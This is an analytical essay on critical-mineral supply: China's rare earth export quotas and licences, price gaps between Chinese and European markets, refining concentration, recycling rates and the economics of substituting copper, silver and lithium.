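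China had been tightening limits on rare earth exports since 2006, and in 2010 it cut its quota by 40%. *Case study Rare earth elements* gives quotas of 50,145 tonnes for 2009, 30,258 for 2010 and 30,184 for 2011. In September 2010 the Japanese coast guard arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near islands that both countries claim. Deliveries of rare earths to Japan then stopped for two months, according to Time's *Precious Holdings*, though China denied interfering with them.

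The price of dysprosium oxide rose from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011. Adamas Intelligence's *Rare earth export restrictions, price spikes and the risk of demand destruction* points out that the rise began months before the dispute with Japan. Smaller quotas, higher export duties and a Chinese campaign against illegal mines contributed.

Buyers made the shortage worse by stockpiling. Sprecher (2016), in *When materials become critical*, reports that some Japanese companies told their suppliers to hold up to two years' stock when prices were highest. A manufacturer that uses 10 tonnes a year must buy 30 tonnes in the year it builds a two-year stock from nothing. After the panic, it can use that stock and buy nothing for two years.

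Many people expected the shortage to last. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that rebuilding an American supply chain could take up to 15 years. Conversable Economist's *The rare earths shortage* (2015) quotes a forecast, made at the time, that substitutes for rare earths in motors would take years to develop. According to the same forecast, few experts thought there would be enough rare earths for electric cars and wind power to grow much.

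The market adjusted faster than that. *Novel Indicators for the Quantification of Resilience in Critical Material Supply Chains* (Sprecher, Daigo and colleagues, 2017) tracked 220 decisions and other events at 40 organisations in the magnet supply chain. Substitution reached 10% of demand a year and mines outside China added 4% of the market a year, a combined 14%. The 2010 quota cut was equal to about 15% of world output, so the two-year recovery is plausible at those rates if companies needed some time to get started. The rates are rough estimates from a short period of high prices.

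Magnet makers also learned to use less dysprosium. They used to mix it through the whole alloy, although it is most effective at the surfaces of the tiny crystals in a magnet. In grain boundary diffusion, they coat a finished magnet with dysprosium and heat it, so the metal spreads along those surfaces. Smuggling also helped buyers. By one estimate, illegal mines added 40% to official Chinese production. These mines did terrible harm to the land and people around them.

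By 2012 foreign buyers were using only about half of China's export quota. The price of neodymium had risen tenfold and fallen most of the way back. Dysprosium oxide averaged about $200 a kilogram in 2016, according to the U.S. Geological Survey, down more than 90% from the peak but still twice the early 2009 price. China abolished the quotas in January 2015, after the World Trade Organization had ruled against them. Quartz's *Why China couldn’t corner the market on high-tech metals* argues that China gave up the quotas easily because they no longer had much effect.

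### Why the refining stayed in China

The political scientist Eugene Gholz called the outcome a "largely successful market response". *Market structure and economic sanctions*, a later study of the embargo, similarly describes adjustments that kept the cost to Japan low. *Trade and industrial policy in supply chains* finds that the restrictions led foreign manufacturers to develop new technology, which may have left them better off. The industrial ecologist Arnold Tukker thought Western governments had ignored a market failure, and Sprecher tended to agree.

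Gholz was right about prices and Tukker about capacity. Rare earths are hard to separate because they react so similarly. A refinery dissolves them in acid and passes the liquid through hundreds of tanks of solvent, each of which separates them only slightly. Such plants are expensive, and the price collapse hurt the companies that had started to build them. Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015, and the mine's next owners sent its ore to China for refining. The Australian company Lynas survived with Japanese loans and a refinery in Malaysia.

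China's share of rare earth mining had fallen to about 70% by 2024, according to the U.S. Geological Survey, but it still refined more than 90% of the world's supply in 2023. The GAO's estimate held up well. MP Materials, which now owns the American mine, began separating rare earths there in 2023 and was only starting commercial magnet production in 2025, fifteen years after the crisis.

### The controls since 2023

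China now relies mostly on licences instead of quotas. An exporter must give the commerce ministry the contract, a technical description of the goods and documents showing who will use them and for what. The ministry can therefore approve sales to a carmaker and refuse them to an arms company, which would not be possible under a quota. It normally has 45 working days to decide.

| Start | Materials | Status in early December 2026 |
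|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Gallium, germanium | Licence required |
| December 2023 | Some graphite | Licence required |
| September 2024 | Antimony | Licence required |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended to 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| February 2025 | Tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum, indium | Licence required |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | Licence required |
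| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths, battery materials | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

The suspensions began in November 2025 as part of a trade deal with the United States. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) report that China announced a two-month extension a day before the suspension of the October controls was due to end. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports a similar extension of the suspension of the ban on exports to the United States. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the licensing requirements imposed on seven rare earths in April 2025 remain in force.

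Those licences had the largest effect on factories. Chinese exports of rare earth magnets fell to about 1,200 tonnes in May 2025, three-quarters less than in May 2024, and some carmakers cut output or stopped production lines. Exports recovered to about 6,100 tonnes in August as the ministry issued more licences. Carmakers cannot finish cars without the magnets, whereas higher metal prices would matter little to them. The IEA calculates that tripling rare earth prices would make a car only 0.1% more expensive.

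The IEA estimates that China's October 2025 export controls, if fully enforced, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This figure is the value of everything made with the affected materials, so it is an upper limit on the loss rather than the expected loss.

### Two prices for the same metal

In spring 2026, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. If the world were running out of these metals, they would be expensive in China too.

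The price of tungsten, one of the metals Ehrlich chose for his bet with Simon, rose sixfold between January 2025 and April 2026, according to the IEA, and kept rising in Europe. AZoMining's *Western Tungsten Prices Trade at 3.74 Times China's, MetalMiner Finds* (2026) gives prices for ammonium paratungstate, the compound that most buyers trade, of $278 a kilogram in Rotterdam and $74 in China on 26 October 2026. In the unit used for the bet, those prices are about $3,140 and $840, and the Rotterdam price at the start of 2025 was around $340.

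The European price therefore rose about ninefold. Its ratio to the Chinese price tripled, from an average of 1.24 before July 2025 to 3.74, so the price inside China must have roughly tripled too. Export controls cannot explain the rise inside China, since keeping metal at home should lower the price there. China had lowered its mining quotas in 2025, and the ore from its older mines was getting poorer. By early November 2026 the Chinese price had fallen to 19% below its level at the start of the year, according to TMTPost's *原材料价格单日上调万元，钨产业链上下游博弈加剧*.

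American policy probably widened the gap. From January 2027, US defence contractors face restrictions on buying Chinese tungsten. In a sample of only 11 cases, MetalMiner, a price-data company, found that the premium for non-Chinese tungsten typically grew by about 28% in the year after such restrictions, compared with 7% after randomly chosen dates.

The Rotterdam price is also based on few sales. Shanghai Metals Market's *Global Tungsten Market's Quintuple Dilemma* (2026) explains that most European smelters belong to toolmakers and supply them under long contracts, leaving little for other buyers. More ore is coming, and the Sangdong mine in South Korea began trial production in September 2026, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *One Market, Two Prices*. But the same source describes smelters as unable to keep up with the mines, and a new smelter takes two to three years to build.

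### Why geology predicts so little

World reserves of rare earths would last more than 200 years at the 2024 rate of mining, and tungsten reserves more than 50. China has about half of the reserves of each. It mines a much larger share of both, including more than 80% of the world's tungsten, and refines an even larger share of rare earths. Its ability to cause these shortages would not have been clear from the location of deposits alone.

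Refining is similarly concentrated for other metals. The largest refining country's share averaged 70% across the main energy minerals in 2025, up from 68% in 2020, according to the IEA. Indonesia is the largest refiner of nickel, and China is the largest refiner of most of the others.

Gallium also has the by-product problem that Mutke and colleagues described, because companies recover it mainly while refining bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. If a refinery sold $400 million of alumina and $10 million of gallium a year, a doubling of the gallium price would raise its revenue by only 2.4%, too little to justify processing more bauxite.

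A higher price can still lead alumina refineries to extract gallium that they used to discard. Supply can grow this way until every refinery recovers all it can, and that limit is far off because most refineries outside China recover none. Plants in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan used to produce gallium but stopped in the 2010s, when Chinese gallium was cheap. The present shortage comes mostly from a lack of equipment and skills, which would take years to fix but would not require new deposits.

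Rare earths occur together, so a mine that digs more ore for its dysprosium also produces much more cerium, which is already in surplus. The extra cerium lowers the price of cerium and makes the mine less profitable.

### Removing the largest supplier

The IEA measures this kind of exposure with a method from the planning of gas and power networks, the N-1 test. It leaves out the largest supplier and that country's own demand, then compares what remains:

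coverage = (world supply − largest supplier's output) ÷ (world demand − largest supplier's demand).

Suppose the world refines 100,000 tonnes of a metal and uses 95,000. One country refines 85,000 tonnes and uses 55,000. The world has a surplus of 5,000 tonnes, but the other countries refine 15,000 tonnes and use 40,000, so their own output covers only 37.5% of their demand.

The next table gives the IEA's results for refined materials in 2035, from its 2025 edition and under stated policies.

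| Mineral | Share of remaining demand covered |
|---|---|
| Graphite | 35–40% |
| Rare earths | 35–40% |
| Nickel | less than 55% |
| Lithium | 65% |
| Cobalt | 65% |
| Copper | almost all |

Copper does well because China, its largest refiner, is also its largest user. The results depend heavily on the assumptions. Another IEA calculation for 2035, for example, gives only 25–30% for cobalt.

The test is a scenario, not a forecast. It is harsher than anything China has done, because it assumes that all of the supplier's exports stop at once, with no stockpiles or substitution. But it is too mild in one respect, because much of China's demand for rare earths comes from making magnets for export. If those exports stopped too, other countries would need more metal than the test assumes.

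### Were warnings of concentration better?

In mid-2010, before the dispute with Japan, an expert group advising the European Commission examined 41 raw materials and classed 14 as critical. It judged them by their economic importance, how concentrated their supply was and how easily they could be replaced, and explicitly excluded geological scarcity. The controls China introduced between 2023 and 2025 covered seven of those 14: antimony, gallium, germanium, graphite, indium, rare earths and tungsten. Of the other 27 materials, they covered only molybdenum and tellurium. Congo's quotas later restricted cobalt, also one of the 14.

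China was already limiting rare earth exports in 2010, so listing rare earths was hardly a prediction. Even without them, the list did far better than the exhaustion dates in *The Limits to Growth*. This is because a government that wants leverage will restrict materials that it dominates and that others cannot easily replace, and the expert group was measuring almost the same things.

But the list had no dates, and a company that stockpiled gallium in 2010 would have waited thirteen years for export controls. Forecasts with a date have a poorer record. Time wrote after the crash that the price explosions of 2010 and 2011 were unlikely to return, although it expected China's hold on other raw materials to cause trouble again. MetalMiner says its tungsten index gave a warning about 270 days before the 2025 controls, but one success is weak evidence without the number of false alarms, and the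 company has an interest in advertising the success.

Supply concentration is therefore a better guide than reserves to which metals a government might withhold, but it doesn't indicate when the government will do so or how long the shortage will last.

### Is the market adjusting again?

Some of the response resembles that of 2010. *Europe's tungsten revival faces a race against China* (Vella, 2026) reports that European tungsten projects are moving ahead. New refineries in the United States and higher output in Malaysia reduced China's share of rare earth refining to 85% in 2025. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) projects that this share will fall to 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time.

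Gallium is the best evidence that adjustment is slower this time. More than two and a half years after China introduced export licences, gallium still cost five times as much in Europe as in China. The rare earth market had recovered from the 2010 disruption within two years. Licences that name the final user also leave less room for resale than the old quotas did, and China now restricts some of the refining technology that competitors would need. The IEA expects rare earth mines outside China to have a capacity of nearly 50,000 tonnes by 2035, but refineries there to have less than 40,000 tonnes and makers of metal, alloys and magnets about 18,000 tonnes.

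The suspensions also make refineries outside China a risky investment. These refineries cost about 50% more to run on average, so they need high prices, which could fall if China made the suspensions permanent and issued licences freely. Two-month extensions give investors little to plan with. Molycorp had no price guarantee when prices collapsed after 2011, but in July 2025 the US Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, well above the market price at the time.

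## Recycling and substitution

Buyers who lose access to a metal can recover it from scrap or find ways to need less of it, without waiting for new mines and refineries. Forecasters have misjudged both responses. The Paley Commission, for example, overestimated how much metal Americans would recover from scrap and underestimated how much they would save through new technology.

### Two recycling rates

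People use "recycling rate" for at least two different measures, which UNEP's *Recycling Rates of Metals* (2011) defines separately:

end-of-life recycling rate = metal recovered from discarded products ÷ metal in discarded products

recycled content = scrap used in production ÷ all metal used in production.

Recycled content includes both old scrap, from discarded products, and new scrap, such as offcuts and rejects from factories. It can therefore be much higher than the end-of-life recycling rate, which covers only old scrap. For gallium, UNEP puts recycled content at 25–50% and the end-of-life recycling rate at less than 1%.

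Suppose a chip maker starts with 100 kilograms of gallium. Of this, 40 kilograms end up as sawing dust and broken wafers, which a refiner cleans and returns. The other 60 kilograms go into chips that nobody recycles. The next batch has 40% recycled content, but the company must still buy 60 kilograms of new gallium to make it. If exports from China stopped, the company's scrap could not replace any of those 60 kilograms.

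Scrap contributed about 30% of the US copper supply in 2025 (Flanagan, 2026, *Copper*). Of that copper, 760,000 tonnes came from new scrap and 160,000 tonnes from old scrap, which equalled 7% of consumption. The old-scrap share is higher for aluminium, at 28% of US consumption (Merrill, 2026, *Aluminum*), partly because drinks cans return to the smelter within weeks.

The next table gives world figures, except that the end-of-life recycling rate for cobalt and the lower end-of-life rates for copper and aluminium are US estimates. UNEP's end-of-life rates mostly describe 2000–05, and nobody has since estimated rates for as many metals.

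| Metal | End-of-life recycling rate | Recycled share of supply, latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 43–53% | 33%, or 10–17% without scrap that factories melt directly |
| Aluminium | 42–70% | 26% |
| Cobalt | 68% | 16% |
| Lithium | less than 1% | about 4% |
| Rare earths | less than 1% | small, mostly from factory scrap |

The two lower figures for copper come from the IEA, which gave 17% in 2024 and about 10% in 2026. Both exclude scrap that factories melt without refining. A real fall of that size in two years is implausible, so the agency probably changed its definition or its data.

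The IEA's *Recycling can bring multiple benefits* reports that recyclers recovered 20% of the lithium in the battery scrap available in 2023. This recovery rate is five times lithium's share in the table because there was little scrap compared with demand.

### Why growth limits scrap

Even perfect recycling cannot supply much of a fast-growing market. Suppose demand grows at a rate *g* and products last *L* years. If demand today is *D*, the products now wearing out contain the metal that buyers used *L* years ago, which was *D* ÷ (1 + *g*)ᴸ. If recyclers recover a fraction *r* of it, then

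share of demand met = *r* × (1 + *g*)⁻ᴸ.

The table assumes that recyclers recover 90%.

| Annual growth in demand | Products last 12 years | Products last 18 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 63% | 53% |
| 10% | 29% | 16% |
| 25% | 6% | 2% |
| 35% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

Battery demand grew by more than 35% in 2025. If demand grows 25% a year and products last 12 years, raising the recovery rate from 90% to 100% would increase the share of demand that recycled material could meet only from 6% to 7%. Slower growth would raise that share much more, but with a delay. If demand stopped growing, old products could meet 90% of it after 12 years, at a 90% recovery rate.

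A recovery rate of 90% is also optimistic, because some metal is lost at each stage. If 60% of discarded products are collected, sorting keeps 90% of their metal and refining recovers 95% of that, the overall recovery rate is 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 51%. The largest losses are usually in collection. The IEA found that only a quarter of the world's electronic waste was documented as collected and recycled in 2022. The collection rate was 40–50% in Europe and North America and about 1% in Africa.

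The formula leaves out new scrap and differences in how long products last, but it still separates two problems that call for different remedies. Lithium recyclers have too few old batteries to process, whereas copper recyclers could recover much more from products that people already throw away.

### The projection for 2040

The IEA's *Executive summary* for 2026 projects that the average recycled share for the main energy minerals will rise from about 10% now to close to 20% by 2040 under today's policies. According to Resource Recycling (2026), a trade magazine, the projected share rises from about 10% to 20% for copper and from 16% to 25% for cobalt, while recycled lithium grows 25-fold to around 250,000 tonnes a year by 2050.

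Rearranging the formula shows how much recyclers would have to recover:

*r* = target share × (1 + *g*)ᴸ.

If copper products last 30 years and demand has grown by 2% a year, recyclers must recover 36% of discarded copper to supply 20% of demand. UNEP's estimate of the recovery rate two decades ago was already higher, although it also counted copper that factories melt directly. For cobalt, a 12-year product life and 2.5% annual growth would require a recovery rate of 34%. Both rates seem achievable.

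The recent record is less encouraging. Including scrap that factories melt directly, copper's recycled share fell from 37% in 2015 to 33% in 2023, and nickel's fell from 35% to 31%. Aluminium's rose, but only from 24% to 26%. The IEA expects this to change because the large amounts of copper bought during the boom years will start to become scrap around 2030. I think the direction is probably right, but a doubling by 2040 also depends on better collection, which governments have often promised but less often achieved.

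Recycling of rare earths is much further behind. The European Union aims to be able to meet at least 25% of its annual consumption of strategic raw materials, including rare earths, from recycling by 2030, according to S&P Global. If magnets last 12 years and demand has grown by 5% a year, the EU would have to recover 45% of the rare earths in old products to reach that share. The IEA estimates that less than 15% of old magnets are collected. In the United States, USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026) reports that recyclers recovered "limited quantities" from batteries, magnets and lamps. The EU could meet its goal for some metals, but it will almost certainly miss it for rare earths.

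### Forecasts of battery scrap

Forecasts of battery scrap depend heavily on the assumed battery life. A forecaster in 2017 who assumed eight years, the length of a typical warranty, would have expected the batteries from the 1.2 million electric cars sold that year to reach recyclers in 2025. If batteries last 12 years instead, the scrap in 2025 came from the roughly 200,000 electric cars sold in 2013, which also had smaller packs.

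Even 12 years may be too short. In 2025, Viet Nguyen-Tien and colleagues estimated from British vehicle inspection records that battery cars last 18.4 years on average, almost as long as petrol cars. Few electric cars are that old, so the figure relies on extrapolation, but it is consistent with recyclers' reports that few car batteries have reached them.

Nobody publishes a reliable world total for retired car batteries, so the early forecasts cannot be checked in tonnes. The best available evidence is the makeup of battery scrap, most of which still comes from factories and old electronics. In 2024 the IEA expected factory scrap to make up two-thirds of the material available for recycling even in 2030, with used vehicle and storage batteries becoming the main source from 2035.

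Companies built battery recycling plants well before there was enough scrap to fill them. If they completed every project they had announced by 2024, the plants could process seven times the material available in 2030. The Canadian recycler Li-Cycle stopped building its main American plant in 2023 and filed for bankruptcy protection in 2025. Resource Recycling (2026) reported in November that the chemical company BASF was selling its battery recycling assets to a German competitor, Cylib. The surplus capacity may not last, because on the same 2024 figures, available scrap would exceed announced capacity by 60% in 2040.

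In 2024 the IEA expected China's share of the capacity to recover metals from batteries to fall from 80% to 70% by 2030, but by 2026 it had risen to 90%, so the forecast already looks doubtful. Recycling can protect a country from export controls only if the country can turn its own scrap into usable metal, and few countries other than China can do this.

The switch to LFP batteries eased demand for cobalt but removed much of the financial incentive to recycle old batteries, because lithium is the only expensive metal in LFP batteries. The 0.53 kilograms of lithium carbonate equivalent in a kilowatt-hour of batteries was worth $34 at the average price in 2022 and less than $5 in 2025, before collection and processing costs. Regulation can make up for the weaker incentive. American recyclers process 99% of lead-acid car batteries, although the scrap is worth little.

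Reusing batteries further delays the supply of scrap. A battery too weak for a car may still store electricity for a solar farm, and the American recycler Redwood Materials started a business in 2025 that uses old packs this way. If a battery is used for eight extra years in a market growing by 10% a year, the share of demand that its metal can later meet falls by about half. In return, each reused battery replaces a new one, but the IEA expects reuse to meet only around 10% of storage demand by 2050.

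Exports matter more for individual countries. If rich countries and China export used electric cars as they now export used petrol cars, they could lose a quarter of their battery scrap by 2050.

### When switching pays

Manufacturers can use less of a metal in the same design, replace it with another material, or adopt a different technology that does not need it. After 2010, magnet makers reduced their use of dysprosium by learning to put it only where it was needed. Carmakers changed technology when they switched to lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries, which contain no nickel or cobalt.

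For the second and third, a simple calculation gives the price at which a switch pays:

break-even price = (extra cost of the substitute + value of lost performance) ÷ amount of metal saved.

The extra cost excludes the cost of the metal being replaced. Companies rarely publish the extra cost, so the calculations below use plausible round numbers. These calculations illustrate which factors affect the result and are not forecasts.

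### Silver in solar cells

Manufacturers print fine lines of silver on the surface of solar cells to carry electricity out of them. In 2015 they used about 60 million ounces of silver for about 50 gigawatts of panels, or 0.037 grams per watt. In 2024 they used just under 200 million ounces for about 600 gigawatts, or 0.010 grams per watt. Most of the reduction per watt came from printing thinner lines.

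The price of silver then rose from about $30 an ounce at the start of 2025 to about $72 at the end. The Silver Institute's *Silver News* (2026) reports a further rise of 11% by 9 February 2026, which brought the price to about $80. For a panel using 0.010 grams of silver per watt, the cost of that silver rose from 1 cent per watt to 2.6 cents, when whole panels sold for roughly 10 cents per watt.

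Supply hardly responded, because most silver is mined as a by-product of other metals. In *Global silver investment to remain strong in 2026*, the Silver Institute forecast that mine output would grow by 1% in 2026, to 820 million ounces, and that recycling would grow by 7%, passing 200 million ounces for the first time since 2012. It still projected a deficit of 67 million ounces, the sixth in a row. If solar manufacturers made as many panels as in 2024, they could close a gap of that size by using a third less silver per watt.

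Copper conducts almost as well as silver and costs about a two-hundredth as much. But copper atoms can move into the silicon and ruin the cell, so manufacturers have to add a barrier layer and protect the metal from oxygen. Suppose this costs 1 cent per watt and saves 0.009 grams of silver. Suppose also that the panel loses 0.5% of its output, which is worth 0.3 cents if the whole installation costs 60 cents per watt. The break-even price is

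$0.013 ÷ 0.009 = $1.44 per gram, or about $45 an ounce.

Switching would not have saved money at the start of 2025 but would have saved a good deal a year later. But if the extra processing cost 2 cents, the break-even price would be about $80, and a manufacturer would have had little reason to switch even in February 2026.

The Chinese company Aiko already sells panels with copper contacts. Longi, one of the largest manufacturers, announced in early 2026 that it would start mass production with base metals that year. Converting much of the industry will probably take several years, since each factory needs new equipment. Buyers also expect panels to last 25 years or more, and nobody has that much experience with copper contacts outdoors.

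### Aluminium in cables

Aluminium conducts about 61% as well as copper, so an aluminium cable needs a cross-section 64% larger to carry the same current with the same losses. But aluminium is much less dense, so about 0.49 tonnes of it can replace a tonne of copper.

At the average US price in 2025, that much aluminium cost about $1,900, while copper cost $10,600 a tonne. Counting only the cost of the metal, aluminium would be cheaper at any copper price seen in decades. Power companies have long used it for overhead lines, where thickness matters little.

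Elsewhere the extra size is expensive. Aluminium cable is about 28% wider than copper cable, so it needs more insulation and bigger ducts. It also needs special connectors. If these add $4,000 for each tonne of copper replaced, the break-even copper price is $5,900 a tonne. If a crowded duct or a compact machine adds $10,000, the break-even price is $11,900, and copper was still cheaper in 2025. The saving on a finished cable is also limited, because copper makes up only 10–15% of the price of transformers and power cables, according to the IEA.

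In the United States, there was less price incentive to switch from copper to aluminium in 2025, despite record copper prices. By Flanagan's and Merrill's figures, copper cost 3.3 times as much per pound as aluminium in 2024 but only 2.7 times as much in 2025. Tariffs of up to 50% had pushed up the American aluminium price by 39%, while the copper price rose by 14%.

Switching materials too quickly can be dangerous. When copper became expensive in the 1960s, American builders put aluminium wiring in about 2 million homes. The metal loosened at the connections, which overheated and caused fires. Builders largely stopped using it in the 1970s, and better alloys and connectors have since reduced the risk. Power companies need perhaps a few years to approve a new type of cable, but they replace old cables over decades, so aluminium mainly affects the demand for copper in new lines.

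### Sodium-ion batteries

A sodium-ion battery works like a lithium-ion battery, but sodium ions carry the charge. Sodium is cheap and available almost everywhere. The cells can also use aluminium foil where lithium-ion cells need copper.

Suppose a sodium-ion cell costs $10 more per kilowatt-hour than an LFP cell when lithium carbonate is at its 2025 average of $9,000 a tonne. The sodium-ion cell saves 0.53 kilograms of lithium carbonate per kilowatt-hour, so the carbonate price would have to rise by about $19,000, to $28,000 a tonne, before the sodium-ion cell became cheaper. The price was well above that in 2022 and 2023 and well below it in 2021, 2024 and 2025. If the cost difference were only $5, the break-even price would be about $18,000 a tonne, close to the actual price in spring 2026.

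Sodium cells are heavier than LFP cells that store the same energy. The Chinese manufacturer CATL announced a sodium cell in 2025 that stores 175 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with 205 for the best LFP cells. The cells for a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery would therefore weigh about 343 kilograms instead of 293. The extra weight matters less for grid storage, and sodium cells work better in the cold.

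CATL showed its first sodium-ion cell in 2021 and planned mass production of a newer one for the end of 2025, after the lithium price had risen and collapsed. The American manufacturer Natron closed in September 2025, when lithium was cheap and it could not raise money. This weakens the argument that substitutes will limit prices, because a substitute takes years to develop and a temporary fall in the metal's price can bankrupt the companies working on it. Now that large factories can make sodium-ion cells, the cells should limit how long lithium can stay very expensive, but they could not have prevented a spike like the one in 2022.

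### Where substitution falls short

Some materials have no good substitute in certain uses. The IEA names chromium in stainless steel, titanium in light, strong alloys, and germanium in high-performance optical fibre. Phosphorus is even harder to replace, because crops cannot grow without it. Ewing lists nickel-based alloys and ceramics as possible replacements for cobalt in jet engines, but warns that cobalt substitutes can cost more or perform worse. About half of the cobalt used in the United States goes into heat-resistant alloys like those in jet engines.

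Substitution can prevent a shortage even if it works only in some uses. Every car with an LFP battery leaves more cobalt for jet engines, whose makers can pay far more for it. All industrial uses of cobalt together took about 56,000 tonnes in 2025, roughly a fifth of total demand. This supports Tilton's optimism about metals with one large use that is easy to replace. The argument is weaker for chromium, because its largest use is stainless steel, where it is hard to replace.

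Total use of a material can also rise while each product uses less of it. Between 2015 and 2024, the silver in solar panels fell by 13% a year per watt. But the capacity of new panels grew by 32% a year, so solar manufacturers' use of silver more than tripled. To keep their use level, they would have had to cut silver per watt by 24% a year. They came close in 2024, when installations grew by about a third and silver use by only 2%.

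This was not mainly a rebound effect of the kind Jevons described. Panel prices have fallen by around 50 cents per watt since 2015, and the silver saved accounts for less than 3 cents of that at $30 an ounce. Solar power would have grown quickly even without the silver savings, but it would have needed over 700 million ounces of silver in 2024, most of what the world's mines produce in a year.

A substitute can be plentiful in the ground and still depend on the same supplier. Merrill reports that there is enough bauxite, the ore of aluminium, to meet demand "well into the future". But China produces about 61% of the world's aluminium, compared with 48% of its refined copper, and the Hormuz crisis forced several Gulf smelters to cut output. A power company that replaced copper with aluminium because it feared export controls could end up more exposed to them. Switching to sodium-ion batteries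 could create the same problem, since most factories that can make the cells are in China.
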